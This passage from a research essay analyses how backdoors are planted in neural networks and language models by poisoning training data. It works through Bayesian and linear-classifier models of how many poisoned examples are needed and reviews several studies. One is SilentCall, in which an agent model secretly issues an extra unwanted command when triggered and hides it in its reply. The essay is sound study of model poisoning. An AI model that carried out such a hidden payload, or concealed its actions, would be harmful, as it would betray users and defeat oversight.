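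Milder restrictions have a similar but weaker effect. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that making classifiers simpler, for instance by penalizing large weights more heavily, made them more robust to backdoors. The restriction may have raised K, but it could equally have lowered G, since a classifier with small weights makes less confident predictions and gains less from getting a poisoned example right.

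*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough to backdoor a linear model. The Bayesian account allows this, since it requires only that the gain from that example exceed K.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, propose a different mechanism that doesn't involve a prior. They analyze a single artificial neuron that separates two clusters of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one cluster, shifts those points a distance α along a trigger direction, and gives them the wrong label. If the neuron's features stay fixed during training, the shift needed for a given attack success rate scales as π^(−1/2). If the neuron can learn a new feature, the poison creates a detector whose effect on a triggered input grows with the fourth power of α, and the shift needed scales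 only as π^(−1/4). With the learned feature, cutting the poison a hundredfold requires a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times. The exponents measured on standard image collections were close to these values. On handwritten digits, with 1 percent poison and a shift of 1, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time with the learned feature and 15 percent without it.

Seddik and Seddik offer this as an explanation for the near-constant count, but it is incomplete. For a trigger of fixed strength, their formula requires a fixed fraction of poison, so the count would grow in proportion to the dataset. The trigger would have to become about 2.2 times as strong to keep the count at 250 while the training data grow from 12 to 260 billion tokens, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. Larger models may respond more strongly to the same phrase, but Seddik and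 Seddik don't show this.

Their result depends on the fraction of examples that are poisoned because they minimize average error over an unlimited supply of data, where only proportions are defined. They leave training on finite datasets for later work. Their network also has too little capacity to handle the poisoned examples separately. The neuron that detects the trigger responds along a whole direction in which clean points also vary, so it changes the predictions on clean data, and the resulting error counts against it.

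*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) also works with the poisoned share of the data. In one of its simulations, with 100 training points of which a fifth carried the trigger, the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction in which clean points varied least. That fits the Bayesian account, since clean data provide the least evidence about inputs far from anything they contain. (The formula of Seddik and Seddik implies the same, although their text describes the directions with the most variation as the cheap ones.)

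### Where training departs from the prediction

The Bayesian account predicts the near-constant count of poisoned examples. It also predicts that spacing poisoned batches further apart should not change the total needed, as Souly and colleagues found on Pythia. It is much worse at predicting how other factors change the count.

The table below shows what K would have to be in each experiment if every poisoned example were worth 20 nats. The first four rows use the counts from Souly and colleagues, and the last uses the point at which success became common in *SilentCall*.

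| Backdoor and setting | Poisoned examples | Implied K, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining | about 125 | 2,500 |
| German, GPT-3.5-turbo, learning-rate multiplier 16 | about 20 | 400 |
| German, GPT-3.5-turbo, learning-rate multiplier 1 | about 90 | 1,800 |
| German, Pythia, batches made up only of poison | about 4,100 | 82,000 |
| *SilentCall*'s tool-use payload | about 1,000 | 20,000 |

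The two GPT-3.5-turbo rows differ only in learning rate, which affects neither K nor G, yet the implied penalty changes more than fourfold. The Pythia figure for a similar payload is about 200 times the lowest figure. Different models may well have different priors, but a more likely cause is that Pythia's weights were adjusted on the poison only four times. The grouping would make no difference to a Bayesian learner, because evidence adds up to the same total however it is divided into batches.

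One could try to repair the account by weighting each example's evidence by a factor λ that depends on the learning rate, so that the odds become exp(λmG − K). *Almost Bayesian* needed a similar adjustment to match small networks with a posterior. On the German task, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor of 4.5, so λ would have to grow roughly as the square root of the learning rate. But then the count would give, at best, only the ratio K/λ, because a large penalty with efficient training could require the same number of examples as a small penalty with inefficient training.

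The repair doesn't fully explain the effects of data order in the Llama experiments either. A λ that falls with the learning rate would explain why late poison fails when the learning rate declines, but not why 20 late examples had little effect at a constant rate. Even with the repair, clean training after the poison should leave the odds unchanged, but in practice it often weakens the backdoor.

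Backdoors also appear too gradually for each example to be worth even 5 nats. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers train in place of the full network. Attack success rose above noise at 15 poisoned examples, reached about 50 percent at 19 and passed 90 percent at 23. Going from 50 to 90 percent takes 2.2 nats. At 5 nats per example, that rise should have taken less than half an example, but it took four.

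Training probably passes through many partly backdoored functions, with detectors that respond to some triggered inputs and not others, so comparing only two functions is too crude to explain the gradual rise in attack success. If attack success were simply the probability of B, the rise would imply that each example contributed about 0.55 nats, and nineteen examples would put K at about 10 nats, or 15 bits. Singling out even one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes more bits than that, so the estimate can't be right for any rare phrase of several tokens.

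In *SilentCall*, by contrast, the number of poisoned examples determined whether a run learned the backdoor, but not how strong the backdoor was afterwards. This all-or-nothing result is closer to what the Bayesian formula predicts. But between about 750 and about 1,000 examples, the outcome depended on the random seed, which sets the starting parameters or the order of the data, and the training loss did not predict which way a run would go. A Bayesian sampler would also give mixed outcomes near the threshold, but only within a fraction of one example.

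These departures are much larger than those Mingard and colleagues saw when they compared gradient descent with Bayesian sampling. They describe the posterior as the first-order influence on which function training finds, and batch size, learning rate and choice of optimizer as second-order influences. For the most probable functions, the two methods' probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, or 2.3 nats. At 20 nats per example, a difference of that size would shift the threshold by about a ninth of an example, while changing the learning rate on the German task shifted it by 70 examples.

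The contrast probably arises because Mingard and colleagues trained every network until it classified all its training images correctly and discarded the runs that never did, so they compared only functions that fit the data. In pretraining, a language model is usually trained on each document once, in an arbitrary order, and training stops when the text runs out, whether or not the model has fitted the poisoned documents. A posterior measures how probable each function is given the evidence, but not how many small adjustments it takes to reach that function. In one pass through the data, the number of poisoned examples also limits the number of adjustments toward the backdoor.

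This makes it hard to take the failure at 100 documents as evidence of a prior penalty above 2,000 nats. The models may have had more than enough evidence for the rule by then, but their weights may not have changed enough to implement it. The number of documents needed depends on the learning rate and the number of poisoned batches, which suggests that much of that number reflects how far the weights have to move, although it doesn't show how much.

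The counts are more useful as an upper limit on K. If gradient descent needs at least as much evidence as a Bayesian learner, K is at most the total gain from the examples that sufficed. For gibberish, that is about 2,500 nats at G = 20, and more if the networks were slow to adjust to random tokens. Where several learning rates produce the same backdoor in the same model, the smallest count gives the tightest limit, which is about 400 nats for the German task. In fine-tuning, K is a penalty relative to what the pretrained model already does, not relative to random parameters. The upper limit could fail at very high learning rates, where one large adjustment might install a behavior on less evidence than a Bayesian learner would need. The counts set no lower limit, so they are compatible with a prior penalty of thousands of nats or only a few dozen.

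## Is a triggered behavior really improbable before training?

We can't determine how improbable backdoors are before training from the number of poisoned examples. The counting argument suggests that any specific pair of trigger and payload is very improbable, since it is one of countless possibilities. Control models trained without poison, such as those in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, rarely or never show the planted behavior, which also suggests that it is improbable.

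We can't infer much about K from either point. A backdoor can be rare among backdoors and absent from nearly every clean model, yet still be only slightly less probable than the clean function.

### One backdoor and all backdoors together

Suppose there are M candidate phrases. Take a random network that handles ordinary text well, and suppose it has probability p of showing a given payload after any one of the phrases, independently of the others. The clean function, which behaves normally after all M phrases, then has probability (1 − p)^M. The function with one exception, after one particular phrase, has probability p(1 − p)^(M−1). Dividing one by the other gives

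K = ln((1 − p)/p).

K does not depend on M, the number of candidate phrases. If p is one in a thousand, K is 6.9 nats whether M is a thousand or a trillion.

Backdoors as a group become more common as the number of possible trigger phrases grows. With a million phrases and p still at one in a thousand, a random network would have about 1,000 exceptions, and its chance of having none would be about e^(−1000). The counting argument leaves out this growth in the total volume of backdoored functions.

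The number of possible payloads doesn't cancel in the same way, because p is the chance of one particular payload. If one phrase in a thousand set off some odd behavior, and a million behaviors were equally likely, K would be about 21 nats. So this model gives some reason to expect a larger penalty for complicated payloads, but no reason to expect one just because there are many possible triggers.

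The independence assumption, however, overestimates the prior probability of a backdoor. A real network that responds to one phrase will often respond to similar phrases too. A function that responds to exactly one phrase must also exclude the similar ones, which makes it even less probable before training.

Control models are weak evidence about p. If an experimenter tried 1,000 random phrases on an unpoisoned model and none produced the payload, p would probably be below 0.003, which implies only that K is above about 5.8 nats. Using this method to show that K exceeds 100 bits would take around 2¹⁰⁰ phrases. Testing one control model with the planted trigger provides even less evidence, because it is a single draw however many prompts the test includes.

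### A direction that clean data leave free

A linear classifier shows how a penalty could be only a few nats. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is positive. Suppose one feature is zero in every clean input, and the trigger sets it to 1. Clean data provide no information about this feature's weight, because the classifier always multiplies it by zero, so the weight has the same distribution after training on clean data as before. Suppose that distribution is the standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1.

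If an input has a total of −3, the answer is no. The trigger adds the free weight to the total, so the answer flips if the weight is above 3. This has a probability of 0.00135, about one in 740, or 6.6 nats. If the trigger is twice as strong and sets the feature to 2, the weight only has to exceed 1.5, which has a probability of 0.067, or 2.7 nats. At a strength of 6, the probability is 0.31, or 1.2 nats. K is slightly smaller because it compares the backdoored function with the clean one, and is 2.6 and 0.8 nats in the last two cases. The total gain must exceed K, so one poisoned example with a gain of 20 nats would easily be enough in all three cases.

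The classifier also shows that at least one backdoor can be almost certain to exist even when any particular one is improbable. Suppose the classifier has 10,000 unused features, each of which could serve as a trigger of strength 1. On average, a random classifier will respond to 13 or 14 of them, and the chance that it responds to none is about one in 700,000. But someone who tested one particular feature would almost always find nothing.

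Gradient descent affects the free weight much as Bayesian updating does. The weight's gradient is zero on clean examples, so only poisoned examples move it from its random starting value.

Manoj and Blum proved more general results about this kind of spare room. If a linear classifier has d features but the clean data occupy only s dimensions, its memorization capacity is at least d − s. A capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. In their framework, a capacity above zero is both necessary and sufficient for a backdoor attack. The attacker need not even know which directions the data leave free. If d is at least of the order of

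s · ln(s/δ) / γ²,

where γ is the smallest distance between a clean input and the decision boundary and δ is the chance of failure, then a random direction will work as a trigger. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the few that the data occupy.

They also give an example with no spare capacity. No backdoor is possible if the classifier must be linear with a boundary through the origin and the clean data fill a solid convex region that includes every possible input. But a network can have spare capacity even when the data cover every input. In another of their examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier may change its answer more often than the task requires. It can make an exception at a point by switching its answer just before that point and switching back just after, so every two spare changes allow one more exception.

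Memorization capacity shows that some available function has the backdoor, which makes K finite, but it doesn't show how much volume such functions have. The toy linear classifier does give a volume, but it makes the attacker's task easy, because its payload is just the other of two possible answers and its trigger has a feature to itself. A trigger phrase usually consists of tokens that also appear in clean text, so a language model has to build a detector for the combination, and that probably takes many weights. If a backdoor required 100 independent weights, each above 3, the penalty would be 660 nats. The rough upper limit of 2,500 nats for the gibberish backdoor would allow about 380 such weights. The toy classifier therefore shows that a trigger can have a small penalty, but it doesn't show that this is true of triggers in language models.

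### When clean data push back

Real clean data seldom leave a feature at exactly zero. Suppose that the trigger feature varies around zero in clean inputs, with standard deviation σ, and that the classifier trains on squared error. There are N clean examples and m poisoned ones. Each poisoned example has trigger strength α and calls for a change of Δ in the output. If nothing else about the classifier changes, the most probable value of the weight w minimizes

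w²/2 + Nσ²w²/2 + m(αw − Δ)²/2.

These terms are the cost of a large weight under the standard normal prior, the error that the weight causes on clean examples, and the error that remains on poisoned ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share of the required change that the trigger achieves:

αw/Δ = mα² / (1 + Nσ² + mα²).

The trigger gets halfway when

m = (1 + Nσ²) / α².

If σ is zero, the required count is 1/α² regardless of the amount of clean data. If σ is above zero, the count is nearly constant at first, then grows in proportion to N once N is well above 1/σ². With α = 1 and σ = 0.01, it is about 1 for a thousand clean examples, about 100 for a million and about 10,000 for a hundred million. So the same learner can need a fixed number or a fixed percentage of poisoned examples, depending on how much clean inputs vary along the trigger direction.

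This helps make sense of theorems that seem to disagree. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann and colleagues show that one poisoned example can be enough, but it may have to be enormous. Their linear classifier trains on hinge loss, under which an example stops influencing the classifier once the classifier gets it right by a safe margin. The training objective adds C times the total hinge loss to a penalty on large weights. Let the poisoned example have length r and point in a random direction. Clean examples have length at most R, and the cosine of the angle between any of them and the poisoned example is at most τ in size. The poisoned example can raise its own score by Cr², while each clean example can lower that score by at most CrτR. For the score to reach the safe margin of 1 even if all N clean examples pull against it, r must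 satisfy

r > ½ (NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/C)).

With R and C equal to 1 and τ at 0.1, a poisoned example must be about 100 times longer than any clean one if there are a thousand clean examples, and about 10,000 times longer if there are a hundred thousand. In the free direction, where τ is zero, r only has to exceed 1/√C, however large N is.

Peinemann and colleagues report that, on standard datasets, poisoned examples worked even when they were much smaller than the worst-case bound requires. But an attacker can't make a phrase a thousand times larger, so the theorem is relevant to language models mainly where τ is close to zero.

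The laws that Seddik and Seddik derived describe the opposite case, in which clean data vary along the trigger direction and there is an unlimited supply of them. Without feature learning, the attack's progress from its starting level to its ceiling is e/(e + 2), where

e = πα²T².

Here π is the poisoned fraction of one class, and T is 1/σ when the trigger lies along one of the data's natural axes of variation. The formula for the toy classifier reduces to the same expression if one drops the 1 that comes from the prior, since an unlimited supply of data overwhelms any fixed prior. With feature learning, progress is ϱ/(ϱ + 4), where

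ϱ = πα⁴T⁴.

The extra powers arise because the learned feature responds to the square of the trigger's size, and training also sets the strength of that response in proportion to that square.

Neither expression contains the number of examples, so they don't imply a constant count. The trigger strengths they imply at small poisoned fractions are also implausibly large. Suppose the clean classes are far enough apart for 93 percent accuracy, and the attacker wants 90 percent success with a poisoned fraction of 0.00016 percent, the share in the largest pretraining run of Souly and colleagues. The trigger would have to be about 53 times as large as the ordinary spread of the data with feature learning, and about 2,000 times as large without it.

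Seddik and Seddik ran their image experiments with a trigger along the direction in which the images varied most, which is the least free direction. In both of their laws, α appears only multiplied by T, so a weaker trigger suffices when the spread is smaller, and the required strength falls to zero as the spread does. Their mechanism may well describe how a network strengthens a trigger detector, but the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only if clean data also hardly activate that detector.

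Seddik and Seddik also note that if a trigger happens to point toward the target class, even a classifier trained without poison will often give the attacker's answer. In the example above, a trigger five times the spread of the data with an alignment of 0.6 toward the target class would succeed 93 percent of the time. They reasonably don't count this as a backdoor. But it is still a triggered behavior, and it carries no penalty under the prior because the clean function already has it.

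Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied high-dimensional linear classifiers, where the number of features grows with the number of training examples. They held the poisoned fraction fixed and varied the trigger's strength in training separately from its strength at test time. Attack success rose with the training strength up to a point and then fell. The same happened in ResNet-18, a standard image network, when they poisoned 5 percent of its training data with a two-by-two-pixel trigger.

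The toy classifier gives a similar result. If the trigger has a strength of 6 in training, the classifier can fit the poison with any free weight above 0.5. At test time, a trigger of strength 1 needs a weight above 3, and only about 0.4 percent of standard normal weights above 0.5 are that large. An overly strong training trigger is so easy to fit that the weight is usually too small for the weaker trigger to work. A poisoned example's likelihood gain therefore differs from its usefulness to the attacker, unless the trigger is the same in training and in use.

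Flynn and colleagues also proved, for squared error, that the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which clean data vary least, which supports the role of σ in the toy model. Their formula contains the poisoned fraction, but a small extrapolation gives a dependence on the number of poisoned examples. When clean data don't vary along the trigger at all, the attack depends mainly on the poisoned fraction divided by λ, the strength of a penalty on large weights that they add to the average loss. A fixed prior corresponds to a λ that shrinks as 1/N, so the ratio becomes proportional to the number of poisoned examples. This extrapolation is only suggestive because they proved their result for a fixed λ.

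For language models, the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as clean data grows, which is some evidence that σ is effectively very small. If clean text activated the trigger detector enough for Nσ² to be well above 1, quadrupling the clean data would nearly quadruple the number needed, but Souly and colleagues saw little change over that range. A linear classifier has to use the directions its inputs provide, whereas a deep network can build a new feature that responds to the exact phrase and almost nothing else, so σ can be very small even when every word in the phrase is common.

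### Are triggers easy features?

If backdoors have a small penalty, networks might also learn them quickly. Seddik and Seddik cite a 2023 paper by Khaddaj and others, which argued that a backdoor is simply a strong spurious feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label describes. Triggers in image experiments are often very simple, and Manoj and Blum mention experiments in which altering a single pixel was enough.

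Several defenses depend on poisoned examples being easy to learn. In 2021, Li and others reported that networks fit poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and used this to find the poison. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) trained an image network on a dataset with 10 percent poison, ranked the examples by loss, and kept the half with the lowest loss, which contained most of the poison. They then trained a new network on that half while making it unlearn the rest, and repeated the process with new splits. The network became better at recognizing poison as they did this. After they removed the examples it identified as poisoned and trained a final model on the remaining data, attacks succeeded less than 2 percent of the time.

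Zhao and Wressnegger conclude that a network that has learned the backdoor is much easier to obtain than one that has learned only the clean task. At first, loss did not fully separate the poisoned images from the clean ones, because some clean images were just as easy to fit.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, found something similar by estimating how much information a network's last hidden layer carries about its input during training. In a pilot run with a visible patch as the trigger, the network learned the poisoned images early, and its internal representations of them carried more information than those of clean images. They attribute this to the network encoding the trigger on top of the original picture. That would fit the idea of a backdoor as an addition to ordinary behavior, although such estimates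 depend on noise that researchers must add to the network.

Liu and colleagues also note that Li's group saw the faster learning mainly in early training and did not compare types of attack. Liu's group compared six attacks and found that the type of trigger affects how the network's representations develop, so the pattern seen with one visible patch may not hold for every trigger.

These experiments are weaker evidence about the prior than they might appear, because they used so much poison. Ten percent of CIFAR-10, the standard collection of small photographs in these studies, is 5,000 images, as many as each of its ten classes contains. A single trigger detector can fit all of the poisoned images. In Bayesian terms, the penalty K applies only once, so it comes to K/5,000 per poisoned image, which is less than a nat for any K below 5,000. A class of ordinary photographs requires many different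 features, each of which helps with only some of the images. Poisoned images could therefore be the easiest to learn even if the backdoor had a substantial penalty.

When poisoned examples are rare, a network learns other things before the backdoor. In the pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents, most models learned the gibberish backdoor only about halfway through training, long after they had begun to learn ordinary language. How early a network learns a backdoor therefore depends on how often poisoned examples appear in its training data, as well as on how simple the trigger is.

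How easily a model learns a backdoor also depends on the learner's settings. *Backdoor Learning Curves* reports a range of settings in which models are highly accurate on clean data but still resist backdoor poisoning, so triggers are not easy features for every accurate learner. This suggests that, at least for the classifiers in those experiments, some priors can favor the clean function over the backdoored one without making the clean task hard to learn.

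### Measuring the volume directly

The most direct way to find K would be to measure the volumes of a clean network and a backdoored one. Scherlis and Belrose developed a method that could in principle do this. Starting from a trained network, they move the parameters in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a small threshold, usually 0.01 nats on average. They repeat this for many directions and use the distances to compute the volume of the region within the threshold, which they call the local volume.

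The volume is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. In n dimensions, it depends on the average of the nth power of the distance, so a few directions with unusually large distances account for nearly all of it, and random sampling almost never finds them. Scherlis and Belrose report that the simple estimate is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by sampling more often from directions in which the predictions probably change slowly.

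They also compared an ordinary image network with what they call a poisoned one, which they trained to do well on the training images and badly on a separate set of images. No trigger was involved, so this wasn't a backdoored network. It fitted its training data but generalized poorly. By the end of training, it had a smaller local volume than the ordinary network, as they had predicted. The difference appeared even when they measured volume on clean training images, where the two networks behaved the same. Until about 30,000 steps into training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. They attribute this to the extra training goal, which at first kept the network from learning much.

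The method for producing such networks comes from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), which measured the regions of low loss around networks that generalized well and networks that generalized badly. The regions around the good networks were larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude, or about 23,000 nats. This is far above the rough limit of 2,500 nats for the gibberish backdoor. It shouldn't serve as an estimate for backdoors, though, because a network that does badly on ordinary unseen images differs from a good one over a large part of its inputs, while a backdoored network differs only after the trigger.

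Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates of local volume will eventually help detect backdoors, but they did not test this, and no one appears to have published a measurement of a backdoored model's volume. The experiment would require two matched networks trained on the same clean data, one with poison added. The inputs used to compare each network's predictions with those of nearby networks would have to include triggered ones. Otherwise, the volume estimate for the poisoned network would also count nearby networks that had lost the backdoor.

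A backdoor penalty of 2,500 nats would be very hard to measure, because it would be about three millionths of the 800 million nats that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for Pythia 31M. The errors in the two estimates would have to cancel almost perfectly for the difference to be visible.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that such estimates also understate the size of the whole region, because they cover only the points that one can reach in a straight line from the trained network without crossing the boundary. The same function can also exist elsewhere in parameter space. For instance, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant can leave the function unchanged. The paper argues that numerical errors don't matter when the differences between regions are large enough. This defense is reasonable when comparing networks that generalize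 well with networks that generalize badly, but much less so when comparing two networks that differ by one hidden exception.

Another possible measure is the local learning coefficient, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes as a measure of effective model complexity. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Some parameter settings near a trained network have a loss within c of the network's own. As c shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as c^λ, where λ is the coefficient. A larger λ means that the volume shrinks faster, so the parameters have to be more precise to keep the loss within a small c.

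This connects volume to the poison counts. N clean examples can rule out settings whose average loss is more than about 1/N too high, which leaves a volume proportional to N^(−λ). If λ is larger by D for the backdoored network than for the clean one, the prior penalty should grow as D · ln N. In the toy model with a completely free direction, D is zero. If D were 1,000, quadrupling the clean data would add about 1,400 nats to the penalty, and overcoming that would take some 70 more poisoned documents at 20 nats each. Souly and colleagues would probably have noticed such a large shift in their runs with half and double the usual amount of text. So if training follows these volumes even approximately, D is probably well below 1,000, although the counts can't show how far below.

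In very small networks, it may be possible to measure directly how much less probable a function becomes when one exception is added. In the seven-input system of Valle Pérez and colleagues, one could count how often random parameters produce a simple function and how often they produce the same function with one of its 128 outputs flipped. For the most common functions, ten billion draws would be enough to detect a drop in log probability of up to about 18 nats. The result would apply only to a tiny network with a one-bit payload.

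## Do more complicated triggered behaviors need more examples?

A single count of poisoned examples says little about the prior penalty K, but comparing two counts from the same training setup is more informative. If training uses only a fraction λ of each example's evidence, a backdoor needs K/(λG) examples, and λ cancels when one trains the same model in the same way on two different backdoors:

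m₂/m₁ = (K₂/K₁) × (G₁/G₂).

If each poisoned example contributes the same gain for two backdoors, the one with twice the penalty needs twice as many examples. So if the prior matters, rules with longer descriptions should need more examples.

The condition of equal gains may not hold when the payload changes. Suppose the payload is a fixed command that a clean model gives probability e^(−300). Storing that command might add about 300 nats to K, but the first poisoned example also provides about 300 nats more evidence, because it contains the whole command. A long fixed payload should therefore require only about one more example, or 1/λ more if training uses the evidence inefficiently. A longer trigger adds to K without adding to G, since the clean and backdoored functions predict the trigger equally well.

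The cleaner experiment is therefore to keep the payload the same and lengthen the trigger. Going from three rare tokens to six adds about 53 bits, or 37 nats. At 20 nats per example, learning the longer trigger would take about two more examples. If the inefficiency seen in the gibberish runs applied to every bit, it would take about 66 more instead of two.

### Lengthening the trigger

Kaneko (2026) ran an experiment close to this one in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The payload was always the same short sentence, and the model was supposed to produce it only if all k trigger strings appeared in the input, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko fine-tuned language models on 30 to 10,000 examples and found that a larger k required more examples to bring the error, averaged over triggered and untriggered inputs, down to 5 percent.

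This is the most direct evidence that a longer trigger needs more examples, but it is a coarse measurement of the prior. Kaneko tried only six training-set sizes, each about three times the last. Steps that large can show that the number of examples needed rises, but hardly whether it rises in proportion to k.

The other weakness is that the examples become less informative as k grows. A model that responded to the first string alone would fit every triggered example. Only an input that contains the first string but lacks another shows that the other string matters. Kaneko's untriggered inputs included some near misses, with up to k − 1 of the strings, and the model had to behave normally on these too. If each near miss lacked one of ten strings at random, a learner would need about 29 of them, on average, to see every string missing at least once. A preference for short rules would make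 near misses necessary, but their scarcity also increases the number of examples needed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

In another of Kaneko's experiments, description length predicted difficulty poorly. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The trigger was present if that remainder was at least 512. Specifying the position takes 4 bits, while specifying the 16 weights takes 160.

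With 10,000 triggered examples, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters reached 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new inputs under the easy rule. Under the hard rule, their accuracy on new inputs was 50 or 51 percent, which is chance. They still classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly because they had memorized many of the answers without learning the rule.

An ideal learner that knew the form of the hard rule could work out the weights from a few hundred examples, since each one provides up to one bit of information. Kaneko attributes the networks' failure to gradient-based training. The possible rules are almost uncorrelated with one another, so a nearly right set of weights usually predicts new answers no better than a wrong one, and the gradient doesn't lead toward the right set. The rule may also have a tiny prior volume, but this experiment can't show that. Kaneko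 also proves that any procedure that installs a backdoor purely through labeled examples is itself a learning algorithm for the trigger rule. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient poisoning of this kind can install it.

The easy rule also needed surprisingly many examples. One model's accuracy was 58 percent with 100 triggered examples, 79 percent with 1,000 and 91 percent with 10,000. Yet the rule has only 4 secret bits, compared with 53 for a three-token phrase, and fine-tuned models can learn backdoors triggered by short phrases from a few tens of examples. This is probably because a pretrained model can already recognize a phrase but has no ready way to find the number in a given position and compare it with 512. If so, the number of examples needed depends on the description length of what the model still has to learn.

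Kaneko also tested three published backdoors triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern in word choice, rather than by a fixed string. With 10,000 triggered examples, attack success averaged 84, 76 and 89 percent. This fits the idea that vaguer triggers need more examples than a fixed phrase, but Kaneko reports results for only that number of examples, so fewer might have worked nearly as well.

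### A hidden tool call

The backdoor in *SilentCall* is closer to something an attacker might want. The model, Qwen3-4B, acts as a software agent that completes tasks by issuing tool calls, which are commands that a program runs on the user's computer. The trigger is a 2026 date in the model's standing instructions. The payload is an extra, unwanted command that is always the same. The model issues it alongside the command the user's request calls for and doesn't mention it in its reply.

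The researchers trained LoRA adapters in two passes over the data. In their main run, with 3,181 poisoned conversations and as many clean ones, the model issued the unwanted command on 99.6 percent of triggered requests and 0.3 percent of others. Across 161 runs, they separately varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if attack success was at least 90 percent. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, and it happened frequently from about 1,000.

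Sorting the runs by the percentage of poison instead gives no steady trend. When poison made up 25 to 35 percent of the data, 22 of 48 runs succeeded, but at 35 to 45 percent only 6 of 17 did.

A thousand examples is about fifty times the number that was enough for a simpler backdoor in another study of LoRA adapters. The greater complexity of this behavior probably doesn't explain the difference, because the evidence for the rule should have been ample well before 750 examples. Poison was so common in these runs that the main competitor to the backdoored function was one that issues the unwanted command at random, regardless of the date, rather than the clean function. With 750 poisoned conversations and 795 clean ones, a model that issued the command at the right overall rate but ignored the date would have a total loss about 1,070 nats higher than one that used the date. With only 100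 poisoned conversations and the same 795 clean ones, the difference would still be about 310 nats. Both differences are far larger than it should take to single out one year.

Training seems to put little pressure on the weights to use the date. In the first of these cases, using the date lowers the loss by only about 0.7 nats per conversation, and the model probably has hundreds of other tokens to predict in each one. That would explain why the training loss barely indicated whether a run had succeeded. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed had final losses within 0.007 of one another, but their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

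When there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors almost never fired without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones. With 795 clean conversations, the typical model with an installed backdoor issued the unwanted command on 94 percent of ordinary requests, so the command hardly depended on the trigger. That rate was 0.3 percent with 3,181 clean conversations.

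This makes the threshold harder to interpret. The researchers tested each model by always taking its most probable output, so a model that ignored the date would issue the unwanted command every time if most of its training conversations were poisoned, and never if most were clean. With 795 clean conversations, it would switch at 795 poisoned ones, which is about where installation began. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations had a majority of poison, so we can't tell from the sweep whether a high enough percentage would have installed the unconditional behavior at a lower count. The runs with 3,181 clean conversations are better evidence for a threshold, because all 23 backdoors installed in them depended on the date.

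The poisoned models seem to have needed few extra examples to learn not to mention the extra command. When the researchers gave the original model the same command and its result, it mentioned them in over 90 percent of its replies. The poisoned models never did in ordinary testing. They learned this silence from the replies in the poisoned conversations, although no part of training specifically rewarded it. This fits the argument that examples of a longer payload also contain more evidence to learn it from, but the researchers didn't train a version without the silence, so we don't know how many extra examples the silence required.

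### An agent with poisoned pretraining data

Hu and colleagues studied a similar payload, an unwanted command from a software agent, but put the poison much earlier, in the pretraining data. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into agents in three poison-free stages: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards for completing tasks.

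In the main runs, poison made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, or about 100 million tokens in roughly half a million documents. The 250-document gibberish runs used only 420,000 tokens of poison. One trigger was a rare string, and the other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the model produced the unwanted command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

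| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary text, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary text, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
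| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Models pretrained without poison never produced the command in any test, at any size or stage. Finished agents with the backdoor produced it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues explain that success was usually low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used to test it. The backdoor appeared after supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format. The two later stages had little effect on success, apart from a modest decline for the rare string.

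One success in 32 attempts is a lenient standard. On single attempts, the finished 4-billion-parameter agents succeeded 50.9 percent of the time with ordinary text and 1.8 percent with the rare string. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8 percent chance, about 44 percent of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5 percent did. So a minority of prompts accounted for most of the successes, and the models hadn't learned to respond to the string wherever it appeared.

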